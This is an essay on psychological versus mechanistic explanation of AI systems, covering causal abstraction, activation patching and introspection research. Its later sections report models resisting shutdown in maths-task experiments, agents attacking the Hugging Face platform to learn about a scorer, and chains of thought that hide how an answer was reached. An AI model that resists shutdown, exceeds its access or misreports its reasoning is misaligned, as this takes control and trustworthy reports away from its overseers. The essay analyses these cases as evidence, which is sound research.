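Some philosophers think that higher levels are independent of lower ones. Hilary Putnam gave an example in 1975. A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole 1 inch high. A cubical peg with sides of 15/16 of an inch goes through the square hole but not the round one. The explanation is that the peg and the board are rigid, and that a face of the peg measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner. In principle, someone could calculate the path of every particle in the peg and deduce the same result. Putnam thought this would explain nothing, or would at best be a terrible explanation, because it would hide the two facts that matter. The calculation also wouldn't apply to a peg made of a different material, such as steel instead of wood.

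Jerry Fodor's "Special Sciences" (1974) extends the point to whole sciences. Economists say that bad money drives out good. Money can be coins, banknotes, shells or a signature on a cheque, and these have nothing interesting in common physically, so no law of physics could replace the economists' generalisation. Philosophers call this capacity to take different physical forms multiple realisability. If creatures with very different brains can all believe that it will rain, a generalisation about creatures with that belief will not correspond to any one generalisation about neurons.

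The description "it outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1" is true of both small neural networks, the one with units A and B and the one with units C and D, just as Putnam's explanation is true of both pegs. But the two networks give different outputs when both inputs are 0.5, so the shared description works only within a certain range of inputs, and it doesn't specify where that range ends.

Fodor accepted something like this. He thought the laws of psychology and economics have exceptions, and that we often need a lower level to explain those exceptions. If the woman expects rain, wants to stay dry and still leaves without her umbrella because she is having a stroke, a neurologist can explain what happened.

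We may also not always want a general explanation. Elliott Sober replied to Putnam in 1999 that describing the particles does explain why this peg went through this hole, even if the description is tedious. It is reasonable to want either an explanation that covers many pegs or one that gives all the details about a single peg.

### Filling in the sketch

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver (2011) reject independence more thoroughly. They think a psychological explanation is a mechanism sketch, which describes what some parts of a system do without identifying those parts. Once researchers fill in the gaps, the sketch becomes an ordinary mechanistic explanation. On this view, psychologists and neuroscientists are working on different parts of the same explanation, and either can show that the other has made a mistake.

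Piccinini and Craver want an explanation to include only the details that make a difference, so they can agree with Putnam about the particles in the peg. They could also point out that his explanation depends on the peg's material, which must be rigid, because a soft peg could be pushed through the round hole.

Vilas and colleagues repeat Craver's useful warning that words such as "encode" and "represent" often serve as filler in a sketch of a mechanism. They make it sound as if we know what a part does when we know only that it does something. "Believes" can be filler too. A researcher who says that a chatbot refused because it believed the request was dangerous may have found a state that registers danger and leads to refusals, or may just have described the refusal again.

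Some psychological explanations may not correspond to any inner parts, which is a problem for treating every such explanation as a sketch to be filled in. For example, the remark that a chess program thought it should get its queen out early was a true description of the program's moves, although nothing inside the program corresponded to that thought. Piccinini and Craver's view therefore suits people who follow Fodor about belief better than people who follow Dennett.

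### One cause too many

An old worry is that even if both explanations are true, only one of them can cite the real cause. Its best-known form is Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument. Here is that argument applied to the umbrella example.

1. The woman's belief that it will rain is a cause of her arm's moving.
2. Just before her arm moves, there is a sufficient physical cause of the movement, the firing of certain neurons.
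3. Her belief is not identical with that firing or with any other physical event.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause at a given moment, nothing else at that moment causes it too, unless the event has two separate causes, as when two snipers hit the same man at once.
5. The movement of her arm is not like the death of that man.

Premises 2 to 5 imply that the belief does not cause the movement, which contradicts premise 1, so at least one premise is false. Kim rejected premise 3. He thought that a belief is whatever state plays a certain role in a creature, and that in the woman this state is physical. Her belief can then still cause the movement. But if a different state plays that role in an octopus or a computer, we are using the same name for different states.

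The voltages in a chip are sufficient for everything a chatbot does. If that excludes the chatbot's beliefs as causes, it seems to exclude its features and directions too, since these belong to the calculation and not to the chip. An interpretability researcher who thinks that a refusal direction causes refusals therefore also has to answer Kim's argument, either by identifying the direction with the physical state that realises it or by rejecting one of the other premises.

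Many philosophers reject the fourth. Stephen Yablo (1992) imagined a pigeon called Sophie, trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She is shown a scarlet triangle and pecks. Its being scarlet was enough to make her peck, but she would have pecked at a crimson triangle too, so its being red is a better candidate for the cause. Yablo calls such a cause "proportional", meaning that it includes enough to produce the effect and not much more. Scarlet is too specific, and coloured would be too general, because Sophie ignores green. Being scarlet is also one way of being red, so the two are not competing causes, as two snipers would be.

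Similarly, if a few of the woman's neurons had fired a millisecond later, she would still have expected rain and taken the umbrella. But if she had expected sunshine, she would have left it. So her belief seems proportional to what she did, while the exact pattern of firing seems too specific.

James Woodward reaches a similar conclusion by asking what would change if somebody intervened. In his example, a monkey intends to reach for a particular target. Slightly different patterns of firing could realise the same intention, and the monkey would make the same reach with any of them. Woodward argues that we can't test whether the intention contributes anything by changing it while holding all the neurons fixed, because the intention can't change unless something in the brain does. The lack of such a test is therefore no reason to conclude that intentions have no effect.

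Proportionality doesn't always favour psychology. If Sophie's trainers had rewarded her only for pecking at scarlet, then scarlet would be the proportional cause. And instead of listing every spike, a neuroscientist could describe a family of firing patterns that all lead to taking the umbrella, which might be exactly as proportional as the belief. Kim's supporters would say that this family of patterns just is the belief. They could also say that proportionality determines which explanation is more useful, not what makes the arm move. But we can find out which patterns belong to the family only by changing the neurons and seeing which changes affect behaviour, and this is much easier in an artificial network.

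### Adding three numbers

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues suggest in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) that logic and grammar describe the problems a mind has to solve, while neural networks better explain how it approximately solves them. They point out that people and language models are both worse at judging whether an argument is valid when their knowledge of the world interferes. They add that researchers still need to work out when one kind of system implements another.

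Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose that, roughly, a network implements an algorithm if changing a step in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding state in the network. The algorithm is then a causal abstraction of the network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) recommends causal abstraction as a protection against "just-so" stories, which sound like explanations of a network but are unrelated to how it works.

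Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, and we suspect that it works out *a* + *b* first. We can test this with activation patching by predicting what the network will output after we change its internal state. We run it on (4, 5, 6), where *a* + *b* is 9, and save the state that we think stands for that sum. Then we run it on (1, 2, 3), but put in the saved state. If we are right, the network should add 9 and 3 and output 12 instead of its usual 6.

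The state may be spread across several units. Suppose unit U computes *a* + *b* + 3*c*, unit V computes *a* + *b* − *c*, and the output is the average of U and V. Then *a* + *b* equals (U + 3V)/4, and *c* equals (U − V)/4. To replace *a* + *b* and leave *c* alone, we have to change both units.

| Run | *a* + *b* | *c* | U | V | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 3 | 3 | 12 | 0 | 6 |
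| (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 6 | 27 | 3 | 15 |
| (1, 2, 3) with *a* + *b* from (4, 5, 6) | 9 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 12 |

If we had transplanted only U, the output would have been 13.5, and with only V it would have been 7.5. Someone who transplanted the units one at a time would wrongly conclude that the network never computes *a* + *b*.

Geiger and colleagues write the general condition as

τ(Run(*L*ᵢ)) = Run(*H*_ω(i))

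*L* is the network, *H* is the algorithm and *i* is a change to the network. The symbol ω translates that change into a change to the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. The equation means that changing the network, running it and translating the outcome gives the same result as translating the change and running the algorithm with it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that we can't tell from this agreement alone where in the network each step of the algorithm happens. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each step a separate block of the network.

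One successful swap is weak evidence, and the swap above is especially weak because the output would also have been 12 if the state had stood for *b* + *c* (1 + 11) or *a* + *c* (10 + 2). Taking the state from (4, 6, 9) would be a better test, because the output would then be 13 if the state stood for *a* + *b*, 16 if it stood for *b* + *c*, and 15 if it stood for *a* + *c*. Researchers make many swaps and report the percentage that give the output the algorithm predicts.

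Geiger and others have done this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The network sees two pairs of objects and has to decide whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm is to check whether the objects in each pair match, then compare the results. The researchers couldn't find groups of units that corresponded to these steps, but when they allowed mixtures of units, as with U and V, they found states that did.

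### Swapping a belief

The same test could connect a psychological explanation to a mechanism. Our explanation of why the woman takes the umbrella is a small algorithm, with one variable for whether she expects rain and another for whether she wants to stay dry. She takes the umbrella only if both are true.

Suppose a language model is completing two stories about a woman deciding whether to take an umbrella. In story A, the forecast is fine and she is on her way to an interview in her only suit. In story B, the forecast is for rain, but she is going for a swim in the lake and doesn't mind getting wet. A sensible model will have her leave the umbrella at home in both. A researcher then takes the internal state that he thinks represents the woman's belief in story B that it will rain, and inserts it into the model while it processes story A.

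| Story | Expects rain | Wants to stay dry | Takes umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | yes | no |
| B | yes | no | no |
| A with the belief from B | yes | yes | yes |
| B with the belief from A | no | no | no |

The third row is the important one because neither original story ends with the umbrella, so the researcher couldn't have copied this ending from one to the other.

She would still need to show that the state does more than record the word "rain" in a forecast. She could take the state from a story in which the woman sees black clouds or meets a soaked neighbour instead. She could also check whether the swap makes the woman bring in the washing. If the state passes these tests, it has the causes and effects we expect of a belief about rain.

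Geiger and colleagues discuss three conditions for saying that a state represents something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and the state must be able to misrepresent the thing. Successful swaps would be good evidence that the state meets the first two conditions. It also seems to meet the third, since after the swap it represents rain in a story where the forecast is fine.

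The third condition is harder to meet than it looks, because real matches are rarely perfect. Suppose the umbrella algorithm predicts 94 per cent of the swaps. We would like to say that the model got the weather wrong in the other 6 per cent. But we could write a longer algorithm that adds a separate rule for each of these cases and matches the network perfectly. According to that algorithm, the model never makes a mistake. To say that the model misrepresents the weather, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm even though the longer one fits better. Dennett made the same choice when he called the picture "ten stripes" and ignored the stray squares.

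A good match would show that the belief-desire explanation and the mechanistic one describe the same process, at least for stories like these. It would also give us reason to think the belief is a proportional cause, because the researcher could vary the other details of the state and show that the ending doesn't change.

It would not show whose belief it is, because the belief may belong only to the character, like the landlady's belief that railways are a menace. To test for the model's own beliefs, a researcher would need a task in which the model acts for itself, such as choosing between a garden and a hall for a party it is booking. Even then, other algorithms might match just as well, and the match would not be evidence about whether the model is conscious.

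### Walls that run word processors

Causal abstraction faces an old problem. In 1992 John Searle wrote that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor, because the wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern of their movements must match the program's steps, if we are free to choose the correspondence. Hilary Putnam had argued for a similar conclusion in 1988. David Chalmers replied that a real implementation needs separate parts with the right causal relations, including the right responses in situations that never come up; Searle's wall, for example, wouldn't respond correctly if somebody pressed a key.

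The swap test, which seems to be what Chalmers wanted, needs a map from the network's states to the algorithm's. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if any map is allowed, then under fairly mild assumptions every network matches every algorithm for the task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that each input leaves a different state in every layer, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, that the network is big enough for the algorithm's steps, and that it already gives the right answers.

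This works, roughly, because a sufficiently complicated map can identify each input from the network's internal state, provided every input produces a different state. The map can then contain the answer that the algorithm would give after a swap, and choose a state that makes the network output that answer. The map is therefore doing the computation that is attributed to the network.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to somebody, and the model has to complete the sentence with "Juana". The algorithm they tested first determines whether the giver was named first or second. With a complicated enough map, this algorithm perfectly matched language models with random weights, though these models can't do the task at all. If an untrained network passes a test for having an algorithm, a trained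 network's passing the same test is no evidence that it has the algorithm.

The most popular reply is to allow only simple maps. A linear map can mix units together, as we did with U and V, but it can't do much else. In the mango task, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model was fully trained, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to count this in favour of linear maps, but they admitted that they couldn't justify this formally. We also can't assume that networks always store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that repeat sequences of symbols and store them in a way that no linear map can uncover, though in 2025 they knew of no large language model that stored the steps of an algorithm in such a way.

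A second reply is to test the map on new material. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, the map no longer matched the model. A map that had captured how the model handles givers and receivers should have worked for any names. The proof also guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of examples or use it on others. So the theorem refutes arguments that rely on a perfect match alone, but it is a weaker objection to a researcher who uses a simple map and predicts the results of swaps she hasn't yet tried.

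### A carried one that carries nothing

Simple maps turned out to have a problem too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found linear maps that pass the swap test by joining two unrelated directions in a network. One direction varies with some fact about the input, and the other changes the output when someone intervenes on it.

The main example is addition. We carry a one when we add 27 and 64, but not when we add 18 and 11. If a model carries ones as people do, then replacing its "carry" state in the first sum with the one from the second should change its answer from 91 to 81.

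A toy example shows how a network could pass this test without carrying. Suppose one number in the network, *r*, is 1 when the sum needs a carry and 0 when it doesn't, but no later layer uses it. Another number, *t*, is normally 0, and later layers add 10*t* to the answer. Swapping *r* between sums has no effect. A researcher may instead describe the same state with two other numbers, *p* = *r* and *q* = *t* − *r*, so that *t* = *p* + *q*. For 27 + 64, *p* is 1 and *q* is −1. For 18 + 11, both are 0. If she replaces the first sum's *p* with the second's, *t* becomes 0 − 1 = −1 and the network outputs 81 instead of 91. If she replaces the second sum's *p* with the first's, *t* becomes 1 and the output changes from 29 to 39. Every swap gives the result the carrying algorithm predicts, although the network never uses *r*.

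Sutter and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model that gets over 99 per cent of such sums right. They also found a map that made the sex of a sentence's subject seem to control whether the verb was singular or plural, as in "the man is" and "the woman are", though no competent model works that way. Both maps were only slightly more flexible than the rotations researchers normally use, and Sutter and colleagues proved that, under stricter conditions, even rotations can give misleading results.

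The researchers checked the carrying result with an ablation. When they deleted the two dimensions their map had found, the model's accuracy on ordinary sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and deleting random dimensions left it at about 99.1. So the model hardly needed the supposed carry to add. This is strong evidence but not proof, because later parts of a network can make up for a loss.

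The researcher with the umbrella stories should therefore do the same. If she deletes the state that seemed to be the woman's belief, and the model still has the woman take an umbrella on wet days but not on dry ones, then that state probably wasn't why the model had her take it.

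## Explaining a model from what it does and what it says

Outsiders can't delete or swap the internal states of most commercial chatbots, because the companies don't release the weights. Outsiders can still watch how a chatbot behaves and ask it why, as people do with one another.

Behaviour alone rarely shows which explanation is right. Ben may feed your cat because he promised to or because he wants to read your letters. Both explanations predict that he will come tomorrow, so watching him for another month won't help you choose between them. You need a situation in which they predict different things, such as a week when the letters are in a locked drawer. If Ben stops coming, it seems he came for the letters, though he might have flu. If he keeps coming, it seems he came because he promised, though he might be hoping that you will forget to lock the drawer. Someone who favours one explanation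 can usually keep it by changing an assumption about what else Ben believes or wants.

Researchers do much the same with AI systems. They propose that a system has a particular belief or goal, work out what else that predicts, change the situation, and check whether another explanation would have predicted the result just as well. This is Dennett's intentional stance with the added requirement that each explanation be tested against alternatives.

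### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

In 2025 the research organisation Palisade gave language models a series of maths problems in a simulated computing environment. Partway through, a message warned the model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even when the user had told it to let the shutdown happen.

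Perhaps o3 wanted to survive. Or it might have had no aversion to shutdown itself, and avoided it only because it wanted to finish the maths and believed that a shutdown would stop it. It might also have been trying to do what the user wanted, when the user had asked for two incompatible things. It might even have mistaken the warning for part of a puzzle.

Later that year, two interpretability researchers, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, tested these explanations in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*. They built a similar environment and ran the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 times in each version. They counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately after the warning.

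| Instructions and situation | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems; no advance mention of a shutdown | 7% |
| A shutdown warning may come, and the model must allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Allowing the shutdown matters more than any other instruction, and the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, but the shutdown will also wipe the model, and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
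| Original instructions, but the shutdown comes after the model has handed in its answers | 100% |

The 7 per cent is less worrying than it looks because it includes cases where a model tried to hand in its answers early. Those cases are little evidence that the model wanted to survive.

If Gemini had wanted above all to survive, it should have resisted being wiped, and resisted just as much after the test as during it, but it did neither. If it had wanted above all to finish the maths, it should have kept going even when the user said the shutdown mattered more. The results fit a model that mostly tries to follow instructions and, in the original version, has conflicting ones. The same clearer wording also worked on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

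No failures in 1,000 runs is good evidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3 per cent, but only for that exact wording in that environment. Google DeepMind doesn't claim that the wording would work elsewhere.

The researchers also read the reasoning that Gemini wrote out before it acted. In the 160 or so runs where the user had said that it must allow the shutdown and it still didn't comply, Gemini always wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least save its progress. In 89 per cent of these runs, its reasoning also raised the possibility that the warning was part of the real challenge. Gemini may therefore not have taken the order as genuine in most of these runs, which is a reason not to infer much from this test about what it would do if it took a shutdown to be real.

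### A weak wish to survive

A critic commented under the post that clearer instructions may have hidden the worrying reasoning without removing it. The model may still reason that avoiding shutdown would help it reach its goals, but give explicit instructions more weight. If so, developers could suppress this behaviour with a sentence in the prompt, but they can't write one for every harmful shortcut a model might find.

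Philosophers call survival an instrumentally convergent goal because it is useful for achieving almost any other goal. One of the post's authors replied by distinguishing a narrow version of this idea from a general one. In the narrow version, a model reasons that a shutdown would stop the task somebody has just given it. In the general version, training has made the model try to preserve itself whatever the task. He thinks the narrow version and ordinary obedience are enough to explain the results, so the test is no evidence for the general version, though it doesn't rule it out. The critic answered that he had been worried about the narrow reasoning all along, since a model could apply it to nearly any task.

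By this point they largely agreed about why Gemini did what it did, but they disagreed about how much it matters, which no rewording of the prompt could settle.

The test doesn't rule out a mild preference for survival, because a model with that preference and a strong habit of obedience would also have complied in all the versions where Gemini did. To detect one, researchers would need a situation in which obedience doesn't determine the model's choice. For instance, the user could say she doesn't mind whether the program stays on, and the researchers could see which outcome the model chooses and whether it will give up anything to get it.

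*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes further tests by Palisade, in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested thirteen models. With no instruction about shutdown, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in between 88 and 95 per cent of runs. When the user told them to comply, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was still 67 per cent when the user added that the instruction applied even if it interfered with the task, but fell to 2 per cent when the user said that shutting down should "take priority over literally any other instruction". These figures count only runs in which the model managed to go on answering questions, so we can't compare them directly with Google DeepMind's stricter measure.

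A strong wish to survive shouldn't depend so much on wording, so Grok 4 also seems to have been ranking its instructions. That doesn't explain why it ranked this one so low until the user stated it emphatically.

Google DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer instructions in its own environment and found that they worked less well than DeepMind's instructions. One difference is that DeepMind's also explained what complying involved. The researchers had noticed that Gemini sometimes did nothing after the warning because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown. The strict measure counted those runs as failures to comply.

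Thorstad asks whether such results support fears of an existential catastrophe, and gives four reasons for caution. No serious harm was at stake in the test, it was a single task, most of the trouble came from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4, and Google DeepMind's further clarifications eliminated the behaviour. The last reason doesn't apply to Grok 4, because Google DeepMind didn't test it.

Palisade's researchers don't defend the survival explanation either. They think the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and say they never claimed otherwise. They also point out that anyone who tries enough prompts can find one that removes a given behaviour. This is a fair warning, because a wording found by trial and error is weaker evidence than one an explanation predicted. Google DeepMind's researchers partly guarded against this. They got the idea of conflicting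 instructions from Gemini's written reasoning, wrote instructions to resolve the conflict, and tried the same instructions on two other models.

### What the agents said they were after

Varying the situation is harder when the behaviour has already happened and nobody planned it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to do so mainly to understand how an automatic scorer would mark their test, rather than to steal the answers.

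METR, which evaluates AI systems, based this mainly on about 1,300 records of individual agents, including the reasoning each wrote out as it worked, and on more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from Redwood Research, says in a summary with the same title that the team searched the agents' written reasoning for why they joined the attack. The most common reason was to learn about the scorer, but some agents were looking for solutions to their own tasks, so a judgement about "the agents" applies only to most of them.

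The messages are useful evidence because agents sent them to get help, and misstating what they needed would have brought the wrong help. An agent's actions can also be evidence of what it wants. An agent that wants only the answers should lose interest once it has them, while one that wants to understand the scorer should keep investigating. But METR had far too much material for a few people to read, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable. Even with perfect readers, judging what an agent wanted would depend a good deal on whether its written reasons were its real ones.

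### Four identical pairs of stockings

People's stated reasons can be wrong even when they are sincere. In the best-known study from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings, laid out in a row, was the best quality. All four pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when an interviewer asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had made any difference.

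In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". When they later had to name a detergent, students who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cases, learning the pair raised the frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

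When asked directly, about a third of the students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real knowledge, so they compared the number of students who claimed an influence with the number who had been influenced. Suppose 20 out of 100 students who learned a pair say "Tide", against 10 out of 100 who didn't. Then the pair influenced about 10 students. If 5 claim that it influenced them, the ratio of claims to actual influence is 50 per cent. In the experiment, the ratio ranged from 0 to 244 per cent, depending on the word. For some words no one reported the influence, and for others more than twice as many students claimed an influence as had been influenced.

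Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer what caused their responses from general ideas about what would plausibly cause them, rather than observing the causes directly. The best evidence comes from a study in which 152 students read a sad scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how moved the students were, yet 86 per cent of those who had read the passage said it had made the scene more powerful. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost exactly what the others reported. The readers seem to have known no more about how the passage affected them than someone who hadn't read it could have guessed.

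On this theory, self-reports are right when the real cause is easy to notice and seems plausible. A woman who says she took her umbrella because of the rain is very probably right, whether or not she observed anything in her own mind.

The studies have weaknesses, as Nisbett and Wilson admitted. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their subjects at predicting what would have an effect. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. Someone who said "My mother uses Tide" might have been naming another real cause, perhaps a more important one than the word pair.

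*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the usual conclusion drawn from the stocking study. It argues that critics of introspection confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. Suppose a shopper says she picked the right-hand pair because it was the best. The interviewer had asked for the best pair, she wanted to answer him, and she believed this was it. That psychological explanation of her choice is true, although she is wrong about why she came to believe the pair was the best.

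A self-report can therefore be wrong about where a belief or desire came from and still give a true psychological explanation, but not if it is wrong about which belief or desire the person acted on. If Ben says he feeds your cat because he promised, but he really does it for the letters, his explanation is false and a different psychological explanation is true.

### Thirty-six plus fifty-nine

A model can also be wrong about how it reached an answer. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, for 36 + 59 in one word, it answered 95. When the user asked how, it said it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1 and then added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

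In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used an attribution graph to trace how the model had added 36 and 59. It had followed two paths at once. On one, it combined something near 36 with something near 60 to get a rough total near 92. On the other, it used only the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Neither path gives the answer alone, but if the rough total means that the answer is somewhere from 88 to 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

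The researchers had evidence that the model used the feature for "6 plus 9", because the feature was also active in texts that didn't ask for a sum. In one text, the model had to supply the year for volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature was active there, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for "9 plus 9", the model predicted 1998.

The model's mistake about its own method is easy to understand. Training on sums made it good at getting them right by whatever method worked, but it learned to explain sums from texts written by people, who carry the one. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects also gave the explanation that anyone would expect. People claim less insight into how they remember things. When asked how they recalled their mother's maiden name, they usually say that it just came to them, and the model might have said the same about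 6 + 9.

The question "How did you get that?" is ambiguous. A teacher who asks it usually wants to see a correct method, and the model gave one.

Whether the psychological explanation still holds after researchers look inside the model depends on how much it includes. Suppose we say that the model answered 95 because the user wanted the sum and the model knew what it was. If that explanation was good before, it still is, because it includes nothing about the method. But if we add that the model got 15 for the ones and so believed there was a one to carry, the explanation is false, because that belief played no part in the answer.

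The two methods might also produce different wrong answers. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 and would hardly ever get 105. A model whose rough total is a bit off could get either, since both end in 5. A large collection of wrong answers might therefore have cast doubt on the model's account of how it adds, without anyone looking at its activations.

### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, when the explanation could no longer affect it. Reasoning models, such as o3, write out a chain of thought before answering. Since each new token depends on the text so far, this chain can help cause the answer. The researchers read such chains in both the shutdown dispute and the Hugging Face investigation.

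*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines a faithful chain of thought as one whose steps match the reasoning the model uses. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), researchers have tested this by cutting chains short, adding mistakes and paraphrasing them to see how the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer despite an added mistake, the answer probably didn't depend on the altered step.

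Researchers can also test a model's stated reasoning by planting a hint. Suppose a model answers B to a chemistry question, but answers C when a researcher asks again and adds that a professor thinks the answer is C. If this happens reliably, the hint caused the change. A chain of thought that argues for C purely from chemistry then leaves out the reason the model chose C, even if the chemistry is good.

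*Lie to Me* cites a study that used this method on three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, and found them substantially more faithful than models that don't reason at length. That study used only one set of exam questions and one kind of hint, which can lead a model to agree with somebody's opinion. Other research that *Lie to Me* reviews found that a chain of thought can seem faithful and still omit key factors, and that how often this happens varies sharply between model families. A good result for one company's model is therefore weak evidence about another's.

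Hints are artificial, but models also produce unfaithful chains of thought without them. Suppose a model says yes when one user asks whether the Rhine is longer than the Elbe, and also says yes when another asks whether the Elbe is longer than the Rhine. Each chain of thought may give plausible reasons for its answer, but the contradiction shows that something else was pushing the model towards "yes". *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looked for such inconsistencies in ordinary questions, and found that reasoning models were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

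The Anthropic researchers traced the computation behind one unfaithful chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user said he had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model can't calculate that cosine. It wrote that the cosine was 0.8, as if it had worked this out, but the attribution graph showed that it had divided the user's 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the chain of thought changed to fit. In an easier problem, the model did calculate the square root of 0.64, and a wrong suggestion from the user didn't change the result.

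This false report does more damage than the one about carrying, because the model's chain of thought suggests that it based its answer on a calculation of the cosine, and it didn't. There are at least two other psychological explanations: the model may have trusted the user's arithmetic, or it may have wanted to agree with him. We could test these by having the user say that a reliable calculator gave him 4 but he was hoping for 3. A model that trusted the arithmetic should still work back from the 4, while one that wanted to please him should work back from the 3.

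A chain of thought is therefore a good place to look for explanations, but each one still needs testing. In the shutdown dispute, the researchers treated Gemini's written reasoning as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the instructions. METR's judgement about the agents' motives would be stronger if someone could test it the same way, for example by telling similar agents exactly how the scorer works and seeing whether they lose interest.

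### Thoughts that somebody else put there

Some self-reports might still come from a model's access to its own states. But the human writing used to train a model contains many descriptions of inner life, so the model can produce one whether or not it matches the model's own states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspection.

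1. The report is accurate.
2. It depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model is right, but it would say so because of its training, without having examined anything.
3. This dependence doesn't run through the model's own earlier words. A model that has written about the sea for three paragraphs can work out that it has the sea on its mind, but so can anybody else who reads them.
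4. The model registers that it is in the state before it reports it. If a researcher pushes a model towards the word "love" while it is completing the sentence "I am thinking about", it will say "love" without having noticed anything.

Lindsey tested these conditions by steering several Claude models. He found directions for concepts such as dust, much as Wu and colleagues found one for Paris. He then told each model that he might inject a thought into its activations, steered it along one of these directions, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. The first question was meant to address the fourth condition, because making a model more likely to say "dust" doesn't by itself make it answer "yes".

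Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. To succeed, it had to report the injection before mentioning the word, and then name the right concept. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The injections didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so they weren't simply making the model more likely to agree.

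These rates make a "yes" much more informative than a "no". In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, the model would correctly report about 20 injections and raise no false alarms, so its reports of injected thoughts are credible. If all its failures are denials, it would deny noticing anything 180 times and be right in 100 of them, or 56 per cent, which is little better than chance. In one mistaken denial, after Lindsey injected "ocean", the model said that it detected no injected thought and then added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

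A model can also notice an injection without being able to name what was injected. Lindsey pushed the model's activations in random directions that stood for nothing in particular, and after strong pushes it claimed to notice something in 9 of 100 trials. The words it offered, such as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", followed no obvious pattern. It may have detected that something was odd and made up the words. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a later study of the same ability, therefore scores detection separately from identification. It also tells the model that only half the trials contain an injection.

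Even in successful trials, much of what the model says may be invention. When it says a thought feels like a gentle intrusion, the experiment provides evidence about the thought but not about the feeling. Lindsey doesn't claim to show that models have experiences or to know the mechanism involved. He also didn't find a separate internal state by which the model registers its own thoughts, so his evidence for the fourth condition is indirect. Training clearly matters, since models that had learned only to continue text raised so many false alarms that their reports were uninformative.

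Another of Lindsey's experiments tested whether a model could tell if it had meant what it said. He made it look as if the model had answered a question with the unrelated word "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said that it had been an accident. But when he injected the direction for bread into the activations from before the answer, the model said that it had meant it. So the model was checking its earlier state as well as whether "bread" suited the conversation, much as a person might try to remember what she had in mind.

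But Lindsey had put both the word and the thought there, so the model's claim to have chosen the word was false. Its report met the second condition but not the first. Asking more questions could not have revealed the mistake, because the model would have answered from the same altered state each time.

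## Looking for beliefs, goals and traits inside the network

If researchers could read a model's thoughts from its activations, they wouldn't have to ask it what it was thinking. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes a system that would take in a network's weights and activations and keep a running log of its beliefs, desires and other propositional attitudes. His sample log for a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move.

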